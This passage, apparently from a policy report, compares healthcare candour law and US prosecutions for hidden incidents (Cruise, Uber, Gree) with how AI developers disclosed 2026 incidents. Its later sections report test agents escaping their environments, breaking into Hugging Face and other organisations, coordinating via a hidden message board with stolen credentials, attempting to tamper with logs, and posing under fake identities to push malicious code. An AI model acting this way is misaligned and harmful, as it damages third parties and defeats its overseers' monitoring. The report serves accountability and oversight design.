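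The time limit on prosecution helps providers that hide incidents well. Care Quality Commission's *Prosecutions* explains that the CQC must prosecute within three years of the offence, and Nicholas writes that many of its investigations already take more than two. Yorklea's resident died in July 2021, and her family received no apology until February 2024. If the company had kept quiet for much longer, it might have escaped prosecution. In 2025 Julian Hartley, then the CQC's chief executive, argued that the limit was outdated. Nicholas worries that removing it would leave providers in legal uncertainty for years. That concern is fair for most offences but weaker for concealment, because the provider causes the delay.

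Section 92 of the Care Act has been enforced even less. In June 2026 the Solicitor General told Parliament that the Crown Prosecution Service had completed no prosecutions under it since it became law (Parallel Parliament's *Care Act 2014* (2026)). Like Regulation 20, the offence needs no proof of intent. It is the closest English model for punishing an AI developer that publishes a false count of its incidents.

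Section 92 could conceivably have frightened every provider into reporting accurately, but more likely hardly anyone compares the published data with the underlying records in search of a crime. Even when an offence is easy to prove, someone must first find the false figure. The known Regulation 20 cases support this explanation. They mostly concern families that were told late or not at all, which families can notice for themselves. A family that received a polished but misleading letter would find it much harder to tell that it had been misled.

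Providers must also notify the CQC of deaths, under separate regulations, and courts have gone further in enforcing that duty. Nicholas describes a provider that failed to report the deaths of ten residents and was fined £20,800, about £2,000 per death, plus £60,000 for unsafe care. This case is closer to an AI developer's failure to notify its regulator than any case about families, and it shows that courts will punish failures to report when someone prosecutes them.

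### What patients and staff told the government

In December 2023 the government announced a review of the duty. It invited evidence from the public the following spring and received 261 responses, 94 of them from health or care professionals, 54 from organisations and 79 from patients, relatives and carers. The table uses data from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) to show the share of each group that agreed with four statements.

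| Statement | Everyone | Patients | Relatives and carers | Professionals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose of the duty is clear and well understood | 40% | 34% | 35% | 45% | 45% |
| Providers comply correctly when an incident occurs | 23% | 4% | 0% | 39% | 31% |
| Providers categorise and record incidents correctly | 21% | 3% | 7% | 31% | 30% |
| Providers have adequate systems and senior accountability | 25% | 10% | 0% | 38% | 30% |

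Only 39% of the professionals who responded to the government consultation thought providers complied correctly with the duty, and only 23% thought the CQC's enforcement was adequate. These answers are more striking than the patients' because professionals have some reason to defend their employers. Patients who respond to a consultation on candour are likely to be those whom a hospital treated badly, and satisfied patients may never have heard of the duty.

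The overall figure of 23% for compliance means little because it depends on who replied. It would have been about 18% if twice as many patients and relatives had responded and given the same answers, and 39% if only professionals had responded. The department warns against generalising from these results to a health service with some 600 million patient contacts a year. Many respondents also seem to have confused the organisation's duty with the separate duty that doctors and nurses owe under their professional codes. The Infected Blood Inquiry, which found a serious lack of candour over contaminated transfusions and blood products, published its report about a week before the main survey closed.

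The written comments are more useful than the percentages because they describe how the duty goes wrong. One professional said that some colleagues feel they are declaring their own guilt when they fill in the candour form, even after someone tells them otherwise, so they pass it around until the deadline has passed. In these cases, fear of blame causes the breach that the law punishes. Others described letters based on standard templates, or managers who did not support staff who wanted to be open. Some patients and relatives alleged that staff had falsified notes. Eight months after their father's death, one relative still did not know who had been looking after him that night.

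Respondents also struggled with the rule that an incident must be "unintended or unexpected", because it was unclear whether a known but unlikely complication of surgery counts. Only a quarter of the professionals thought the harm thresholds were clear, and some complained that the NHS's own incident-reporting system defines harm differently. An AI developer that has to satisfy California, New York and EU rules at once will face a similar problem.

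Respondents disagreed about what to do. Many asked for training and simpler language, and some wanted criminal liability for senior managers who fail to comply. The government has consulted separately on regulating NHS managers, including on a professional duty of candour. The Infected Blood Inquiry had recommended extending the duty to people in leadership positions. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Duty of candour review* (2024) promised a final response, but the department's page still showed none in April 2026.

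### More reports can mean more honesty or more harm

Neither opinions nor a count of reports alone can show whether hospitals became more candid after 2014. Suppose a hospital harms 1,000 patients in serious incidents one year and tells 200 of their families, then tells 260 families the next year. If it harmed 1,000 patients again, it has become more open, since it now tells 26% of the families instead of 20%. But the count would also rise to 260 if the hospital had become more dangerous, harming 1,300 patients and still telling 20% of the families, or if it had merely started to classify more injuries as "moderate".

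Counts of breaches are no easier to interpret. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust (2025) answered "Zero" when asked for its breaches of the duty over four financial years. Central London Community Healthcare NHS Trust answered the same request with a list of breaches it had found by reviewing its own incident records. It had faced no enforcement action over them and had not recorded why they occurred. Leicestershire's answer could mean that it had no breaches or that it never checked for them, so ranking the two trusts by these figures might penalise Central London for reviewing its records.

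A hospital can report full compliance while telling fewer patients about incidents. The duty applies only once staff classify an incident as serious enough, so if a hospital records borderline injuries as "low harm", the duty does not require it to tell those patients.

Inquiries avoid some of these problems because investigators read the patients' files and interview the families. Bill Kirkup's investigation of maternity care in East Kent, *Reading the signals* (2022), covered the years 2009 to 2020, and the duty was in force for about half of that period. Kirkup found that better care could have changed the outcome in 97 of the 202 cases he examined. He also asked the government to reconsider introducing a law that would forbid public bodies to "deny, deflect and conceal", which suggests he thought the existing duty was not enough. East Kent shows that a hospital could fail its patients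 and their families while the duty was in force. But inquiries examine places where things have gone badly wrong, so this one can't show how many other hospitals behaved better because of the duty.

Regulation 20 also does nothing to make staff cooperate with such investigations. In July 2026 a health minister answered a question about people who had declined to take part in Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care in Nottingham. The department did not know who they were. In the answer, published on the MP Julian Lewis's website, the minister said the government will extend the Hillsborough Bill's duty of candour to the maternity reviews commissioned this year once the Bill becomes law.

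Scotland and Wales also have duties of candour, but neither makes a breach a crime in itself. Scotland legislated in 2016 and its duty took effect in 2018, while the Welsh duty began in April 2023. Both require health bodies to publish yearly accounts of how they have applied the duty. Researchers could draw random samples of patients' files in England and Scotland from before and after each duty began, and check which families were told the truth. This could show whether disclosure rose further in England, which has the criminal penalty. Even then, English fines are so small that the two countries differ more in law than in the consequences hospital managers face. The published Scottish and Welsh counts could not replace such a study, since they have the same ambiguity as the count from the hospital with 260 reports.

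Other changes happened at the same time. After a further review by Francis in 2015, the NHS created Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns. HCR Law put their number at more than 900. If NHS staff now say their employer treats people fairly after an error, the guardians may deserve at least as much credit as the duty.

### Did the duty fail?

Without a baseline from before the duty, it is hard to tell whether the law made providers more honest. None of the relatives who answered the call for evidence thought providers complied correctly, and respondents complained of blame, confusion and template letters. These responses, and the example of hospital trusts like East Kent, suggest that the law may have added paperwork without changing attitudes. Berwick's group predicted something similar when it warned about defensive paperwork. But the share of families told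 the truth could still have risen, perhaps from a quarter in 2013 to half now, if the families who write to the government are mainly those who were not told.

The evidence that the authorities barely enforced the duty is much stronger, because anyone can count the cases. More than four years passed without a case, six prosecutions are known, and none under section 92 has been completed, so few managers had reason to worry about the law. All six defendants were organisations. We therefore can't tell from English hospitals whether criminal penalties work. More prosecutions would not necessarily have made hospitals proportionally more honest, and might have led staff to pass the form around for longer.

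The statutory duty may have made hospitals more candid by changing their routines, though the argument for this so far rests mostly on what one would expect to happen. Since 2014 hospitals have had to keep written records of what they told families, and some trusts now check these records for breaches. A hospital lawyer who would once have advised silence must now at least explain why the duty does not apply. Changes like these barely show up in court statistics, but the professionals who praised their own hospitals' practice in the call for evidence may have been describing them.

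The duty probably made disclosure more routine in hospitals that were already fairly willing to disclose, but gave unwilling hospitals little reason to fear punishment.

### What carries over to AI developers

Weak enforcement is the most worrying part of this history for AI laws. Legislators who create a candour offence and leave it to a regulator with other priorities should expect a handful of cases in a decade. But an AI regulator would have far fewer companies to supervise. The CQC supervises tens of thousands of providers, from hospital groups to small care homes, and can look closely at only a few at a time. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator with 40 competent staff could know each of them well.

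Fines on AI companies could also be far larger. When a court fines an NHS trust, the money goes from a hospital to the Treasury, so patients may suffer. Berwick's group, discussing its proposed offence of wilful neglect, wanted fines only as a last resort and only where they would not compromise care. A judge has no such reason to limit the fine on an AI company with revenue of $20 billion a year. But such a company would contest the case with excellent lawyers, whereas nearly all the care providers pleaded guilty.

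If the pessimist is right about hospitals, a heavier penalty would not be enough for AI developers either. Their engineers would also need a definition of a reportable incident that they can apply under pressure, and a form that does not seem to ask for an admission of guilt. England could leave individuals out of the statutory duty because doctors and nurses already answered to professional regulators who can end their careers for dishonesty. Software engineers mostly have no such regulator, so a law that copied Regulation 20 would leave most of them without an individual duty of candour.

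If the optimist is right, governments will know it only if they measure how many incidents developers report before they legislate. An auditor could sample agent runs at each developer in the year before an offence takes effect and again two years later. If developers had reported 20 of every 100 qualifying incidents before the law and 60 after it, the law would look like a success, even if the total number of reports had fallen because the models had become safer. When its own duty began, England did not collect the figures that would settle the argument now.

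Bereaved families could ask questions, complain to the CQC and notice when no apology came. Even with their help, the CQC brought only about one candour prosecution every two years. An AI agent that escapes a test without hurting anyone leaves no family to do this, and that is the hardest difference between healthcare and AI to make up for.

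## How hidden failures are found out and prosecuted

Concealed incidents can be discovered even when there is no family to ask questions. This happened in three American cases, involving a driverless car, a data breach and dehumidifiers that caught fire, and each led to criminal charges. Because concealment failed in all three, we can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Cruise and the missing sentence

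On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' (GM) AI developer. The car ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it then pulled over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next morning. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise staff described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems stopped the crucial part from playing. That afternoon Cruise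 filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but never corrected the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

The regulator had the proof within hours. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the whole video.

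Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to obstruct a federal investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted doing so, agreed to pay $500,000 and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government drops the charge if the company meets its terms. The employees Cruise held responsible had left by then, and prosecutors announced no charges against them.

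NHTSA's form required a description of events before, during and after the crash, so a report that stopped at the impact was plainly incomplete. California's form for AI incidents requires only "a short and plain statement", which would make a similar omission much harder to prosecute.

### Uber's security chief

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, was already investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber when hackers got in again in October 2016. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified to the FTC about how Uber protected its data. By 15 November he knew that an intruder had compromised Uber's accounts and might have taken data, according to the Ninth Circuit's judgment on his appeal, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025). The hackers had downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal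 details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't.

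The secret lasted about a year, until Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. When Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony. He received three years' probation. Uber avoided prosecution by cooperating, though it had already paid $148 million to settle the states' claims.

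On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction because Uber did have that duty and he had wilfully caused the company to break it. He had told the previous chief executive about the breach, but this did not help him. The court amended its judgment in November 2025 without changing the result, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that the justices declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026.

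An AI company's security chief could be convicted on the same reasoning, but perhaps only if an agency was already investigating, because the obstruction charge requires a pending proceeding. Misprision requires that someone committed a felony. If an AI agent breaks into a network without any person intending it to, there may be no felony, so an executive who concealed the incident might have committed neither crime.

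### The Gree dehumidifiers

Charley Loh and Simon Chu part-owned and ran two Californian companies that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. By September 2012 they had received several reports that the machines could catch fire. American law required them to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately, but they said nothing for at least six months and kept selling the machines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*.

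Their companies eventually reported the problem, and a recall began in September 2013. California Insider's *Former California Executives Sentenced for Selling Faulty Dehumidifiers* cites a later recall notice that linked the machines to around 450 fires and $19 million in property damage. Because the fires happened in customers' homes, the men could delay disclosure but had little chance of preventing it.

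Prosecutors obtained an indictment against Loh and Chu in March 2019. MyNewsLA reports that in November 2023 a jury convicted both men of conspiracy and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Prosecutors asked for up to ten years in prison and the defence asked for probation, according to Courthouse News. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Loh to 40 months and Chu to 38, with fines of $12,000 and $5,000. Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025) reports that both appealed. Gree USA pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine as part of a $91 million settlement with three Gree companies.

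The product safety law differs from the American AI laws in two useful ways. A company must report once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. The law also binds individual directors, officers and agents. A similar AI law could require a report as soon as tests showed that a model could escape its test environment. But Congress passed the product safety law in 1972, and it took more than fifty years for a jury to convict an executive of failing to report under it.

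### Comparing the punishment with the secret

| | Cruise | Uber | Gree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known inside the company** | By the next morning, 3 October 2023 | November 2016 | September 2012 at the latest |
| **What the regulator was told** | An account without the dragging, then the full video | Nothing about the breach, and false assurances about encryption | Nothing for at least six months |
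| **How the truth came out** | The video | A new chief executive | Customers' fires and a late report |
| **Penalty on the company** | $500,000 criminal fine and $1.5 million civil fine | $148 million settlement with the states | $91 million settlement |
| **Penalty on individuals** | None | Three years' probation | 40 and 38 months in prison |
| **Time from knowledge to punishment** | 13 months | 6½ years | Nearly 13 years |

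Cruise had a lot to lose. California had recently let it charge passengers, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* explains, and GM had put more than $10 billion into the company. The two federal fines came to about 0.02% of that sum. Losing the state permit and halting operations hurt Cruise more than the fines did. Liedtke (2024), in *GM facing Justice Department investigation*, wrote that the collision had "derailed" GM's self-driving ambitions, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxis altogether. The crash would have caused some of that damage even if Cruise had reported it perfectly.

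Hiding the breach at Uber protected a settlement that the FTC had already accepted. When the FTC learned of the breach, it withdrew its acceptance and added new reporting duties. The $148 million that Uber paid the states was only about 0.2% of its roughly $70 billion value in 2016. Sullivan also had a personal reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would have cast doubt on his recent testimony.

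Only Gree paid a sum that seems large relative to the harm, at nearly five times the property damage listed in the recall notice. But an executive who hopes to sell her shares in two years may give little thought to a prison sentence that could be thirteen years away.

### Did companies report better afterwards?

None of the three cases is a clean test. Cruise left the business. Uber disclosed another hack very quickly in September 2022, while Sullivan was on trial, but the intruder had announced himself on the company's internal chat, so Uber had little left to hide.

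Earlier penalties did not always prevent a repeat. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Southern District New York Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* records that GM admitted failing to disclose to NHTSA a safety defect that it acknowledged had caused 15 deaths. GM paid $900 million in 2015. Eight years later a GM subsidiary, run by different people, filed a false report with the same regulator.

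Royal Sovereign, a defunct New Jersey importer, pleaded guilty in 2025 to not reporting dangerous air conditioners. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) links the machines to more than 40 fires and one death. Mondaq's *When Silence Speaks* notes that a predecessor company had already paid a civil penalty for failing to report, which suggests that a civil penalty alone may not be enough. The case can't show whether the Gree convictions have deterred other importers, because Royal Sovereign sold the machines between 2008 and 2014, before prosecutors had charged anyone over the Gree machines.

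### The standing order on automated vehicles

Cruise had to report its crash under an order NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order covers more than 100 companies that make or run vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. They must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. At first they had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those involving a death, a hospital visit or an airbag deployment, and had to send an update ten days after the crash. The version in force since June 2025 allows five days and leaves out some minor crashes.

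The reporting deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. A customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit alleging a crash is enough, so a company can't postpone the deadline by investigating first. Under a similar rule for AI, the deadline would start when a journalist emailed the developer to say its agent had broken into a network, even if the developer doubted it.

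The order still depends on what companies can detect. In the first ten months of data, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Its cars sent crash data over the mobile network and many rivals' cars did not, so NHTSA warned against using the totals to compare safety. Tesla also missed many crashes. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it found that the company mostly received data on crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar device. Only about 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag.

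In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said the fault had been fixed. NHTSA wanted to know whether other reports were missing and whether the late ones were complete. It could see the delays by comparing two dates on each form, but that comparison can't reveal crashes that Tesla never reported. Outsiders can't help much either, because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of crashes confidential.

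The maximum civil penalty is about $28,000 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series. The best-known fine under the order, Cruise's $1.5 million, was about 1% of the maximum for a series. Tesla continued to file late reports after that fine, but if a software fault really caused the delays, a bigger fine for Cruise would have made little difference.

### What could contradict a false AI report

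Suppose a developer reports that an AI agent left its test environment "briefly" and touched nothing outside. In fact, the agent was outside for six hours and copied files from another company's server. Several people and records could show that the report was false, if they were accessible.

| Means of checking | Access it needs | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| **The company whose files were copied** | Its own server records and a copy of the developer's report | Why the agent got out, and who had been warned |
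| **An outside evaluator** | The model, the logs and staff who can talk freely | Whatever the developer does not hand over |
| **Preserved logs** | Storage that neither staff nor agents can alter, and a legal power to read it | Events that no system recorded, and what people were thinking |
| **An audit** | The right to choose which runs to examine, including internal ones | Rare events outside the sample |
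| **An insider** | A lawful channel and protection from dismissal | What other teams did |

The other company may not notice the theft or know whose agent was responsible. Even if it notices, it won't normally see the developer's report, so a regulator could send it the relevant paragraph and ask whether it was true. Legislators would also need to stop developers from buying silence, as Uber tried to do with the hackers who stole its data. They could make non-disclosure agreements unenforceable against anyone who talks to the regulator.

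Outside evaluators can examine the model as well as the incident. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to investigate a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. But an evaluator that needs the developer's invitation may hesitate to embarrass the developer. A regulator could instead appoint the evaluator and require the developer to cooperate.

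Logs are the best evidence of what an agent did, if they are preserved. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find key data from the car. An expert for the victims' side later recovered the data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately.

Developers could make this kind of dispute rarer by sending the regulator a hash of each day's logs every night, rather than the logs themselves. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from the logs, that changes if anyone alters any entry. If investigators later asked for the logs, they could recalculate the hash and see whether it matched. This would expose later editing, but not an agent that switched off logging before it escaped.

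Old logs can also become more useful as monitoring improves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reran the Hugging Face breach through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A regulator could likewise use newer monitors to check a developer's account of an old incident.

A random audit can estimate how many incidents a developer misses, but it is unlikely to find one particular hidden incident. If a developer's agents carry out 60 million tasks a month and the auditor examines 5,000, the chance of drawing the one task in which an agent escaped its test environment is less than one in ten thousand. The auditor would be more likely to find it by examining every connection from a test environment to the internet.

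### The law on AI whistleblowers

An insider can tell a regulator where to look. She may also be the only source who knows that managers received a warning and ignored it.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

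This definition excludes contractors, as well as an engineer who works on billing and happens to discover a hidden incident. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer, but only if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking the law. That could be hard to show for a near miss, since SB 53 does not require companies to report most of them.

The European protection is wider. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go straight to the authorities, or to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of the law, and an engineer in San Francisco may struggle to use the directive against her American employer.

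US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial danger from AI, even if that failure was legal. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill lapses unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

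### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the firings on 2 October, and OpenAI publicly defended its decision a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts.

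OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

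The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

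Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, and some of those may no longer exist. A developer has good reason to guard its model designs, and a policy against leaking them isn't necessarily an attack on whistleblowers. But whatever the truth is, an engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outside safety experts may decide to say less to the next evaluator, even one her employer invited.

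SB 53 would probably not have helped much, because it does not protect employees who report to METR or Redwood Research. If legislators want evaluators to catch false reports, they could extend protection to reports made to approved evaluators and let staff share the information needed for an investigation, while still allowing companies to punish the theft of trade secrets.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked OpenAI what the three had shared and why it was a reason to fire them. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast. OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August without mentioning these warnings. The warnings would not necessarily have shown up on Hugging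 Face's servers or in the agents' logs.

### Proving that someone knew

Sullivan was unusually easy to prosecute. He had testified to the FTC, helped draft the hackers' agreement and approved the false statements. He had also been a federal prosecutor in a computer-crime unit, so he could not easily claim that he didn't know hacking was a felony. Loh and Chu were also easy to prosecute because they ran small companies and had received the reports of fires themselves.

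Large companies rarely leave such clear evidence. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew about the dragging, but that does not prove that whoever wrote the report meant to deceive NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff meant to mislead regulators. Some had expected the video to show regulators what happened without further explanation.

Proving that someone knew a report was false could be harder still at AI developers, because their own systems may help to write it. Suppose a monitoring model summarises the logs of the escaped agent and wrongly writes "no external access". An engineer skims the summary and approves it. Another team knows about the copied files but assumes they belong to a different incident. A lawyer shortens the text, and an executive signs it. The report is false, but nobody who worked on it knew that, and the model has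 no state of mind that a court would recognise.

American law has a partial answer for failures to report. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court upheld a bank's conviction for not reporting large cash withdrawals. It let the jury treat the bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. On that approach, the developer would count as knowing about the copied files. But later courts have doubted that a prosecutor can prove an intention to deceive by combining what several innocent people knew, so the approach works much less well for lies.

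Prosecutors can also rely on wilful blindness, which treats executives as knowing about an incident if they believed it very probably happened and deliberately avoided confirming it. Carelessness is not enough, and the doctrine does not apply to executives who suspected nothing because their staff never raised a suspicion.

Making an executive sign the report helps prosecutors less than one might expect. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and made knowingly certifying false ones punishable by prison. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive tried under that law. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty, and several testified against him, but the jury acquitted him in 2005.

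A better approach might be to preserve how the report was written. The Hillsborough investigators could show what South Yorkshire Police removed because the officers' original accounts survived. A law could require AI developers to keep every draft of an incident report, record which person or system wrote each sentence, and name whoever checked it against the logs. If "six hours" in one draft became "briefly" in the next, prosecutors would know whom to ask about the change. That person might have an innocent explanation, but could not claim that nobody knew the original figure. Staff who wanted to hide something could still agree on the wording by phone or in disappearing messages before anyone wrote a draft, so the law would also have to require staff to hold work discussions about an incident on systems that save a record.

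## How AI developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that AI models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No AI law made it a crime to keep quiet about this, so the cases give some idea of how open developers are without a criminal duty of candour.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. In four incidents, the earliest in January, Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises that should have had no internet access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

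The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident. Between 25 and 28 July it deliberately gave agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models access to the internet. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. For example, they invented fake identities and tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates AISI's disclosure to 4 August, a week after the tests ended. AISI had less to lose from disclosure than a developer would, since it hadn't built the models.

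### The dates

The table compares the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents. Its dates come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the two developers' later statements.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
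|---|---|---|---|
| **Event** | 8–13 July | The earliest in April | January |
| **Discovery** | 19 July; linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | 24 July | August or early September; exact date not public |
| **Who discovered it** | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its own agents | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | Anthropic, after collecting more records for METR |
| **Notice to those affected** | Hugging Face on 20 July; dates for others not public | 27 July, but one of the three had not been reached by 30 July | By 9 September; exact date not public |
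| **Notice to authorities** | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI told law enforcement and the EU's AI Office, dates not public | Not public | Not public |
| **Publication** | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July | 9 September |
| **Later additions or corrections** | 28 and 29 July, 5 and 26 August | 9 September | METR was due to investigate |

OpenAI published its statement one day after connecting its agents to the break-in, and Anthropic published its own six days after finding its first three incidents. Both disclosures were quick, but the evidence had been in the companies' records much longer. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, eight weeks before its statement. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident.

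### What OpenAI's first statement left out

OpenAI (2026) admitted on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and called its findings preliminary. A week later it corrected itself, saying that the more powerful model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release, not a "pre-release" model. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

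The July statement did not mention that OpenAI had received several warnings. In its August technical report, OpenAI disclosed that a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Responders found that agents in a hacking test were using an internal server as an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the damage and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

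OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or realise how important it was. That may be true, even though an internal team had seen some of the same activity in late May. If so, several groups of staff each knew part of what had happened. The July statement also said that OpenAI ran its tests in "a highly isolated environment", and whoever wrote that may not have known what the internal team saw in May.

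Leaving out the message board is harder to excuse. OpenAI now places it "at the heart of this incident", because it let agents that should have been working alone share stolen credentials and divide up the work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company first disclosed the board at a security conference on 5 August. But according to the technical report, responders disabled 311 repositories used for the board's messages on 20 July, the day before the first statement. OpenAI may have learned only later how central the board was, but the June responders had already recognised it as a message board.

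Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as the company's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents had also tried to tamper with logs.

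OpenAI limited what the researchers could investigate. Their report covers 26 June to 13 July, so it leaves out the May warnings and everything OpenAI did after detecting the break-in. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. A reader commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI's power to redact the report and refuse future access gave it too much control for the report to be called independent. The objection has some merit, though the researchers did publish embarrassing findings. They could describe what the agents did far better than what managers knew and when.

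LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists three more incidents that OpenAI has admitted since the Hugging Face breach: its agents took over a German wiki to use as a message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, and broke into a non-public Australian government health portal. Mission Local credits Reuters with connecting OpenAI to the German case, which dated from May. On 28 July OpenAI had written that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. That could still be true, but few readers would have expected from it a later admission about a government portal.

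### What Anthropic corrected

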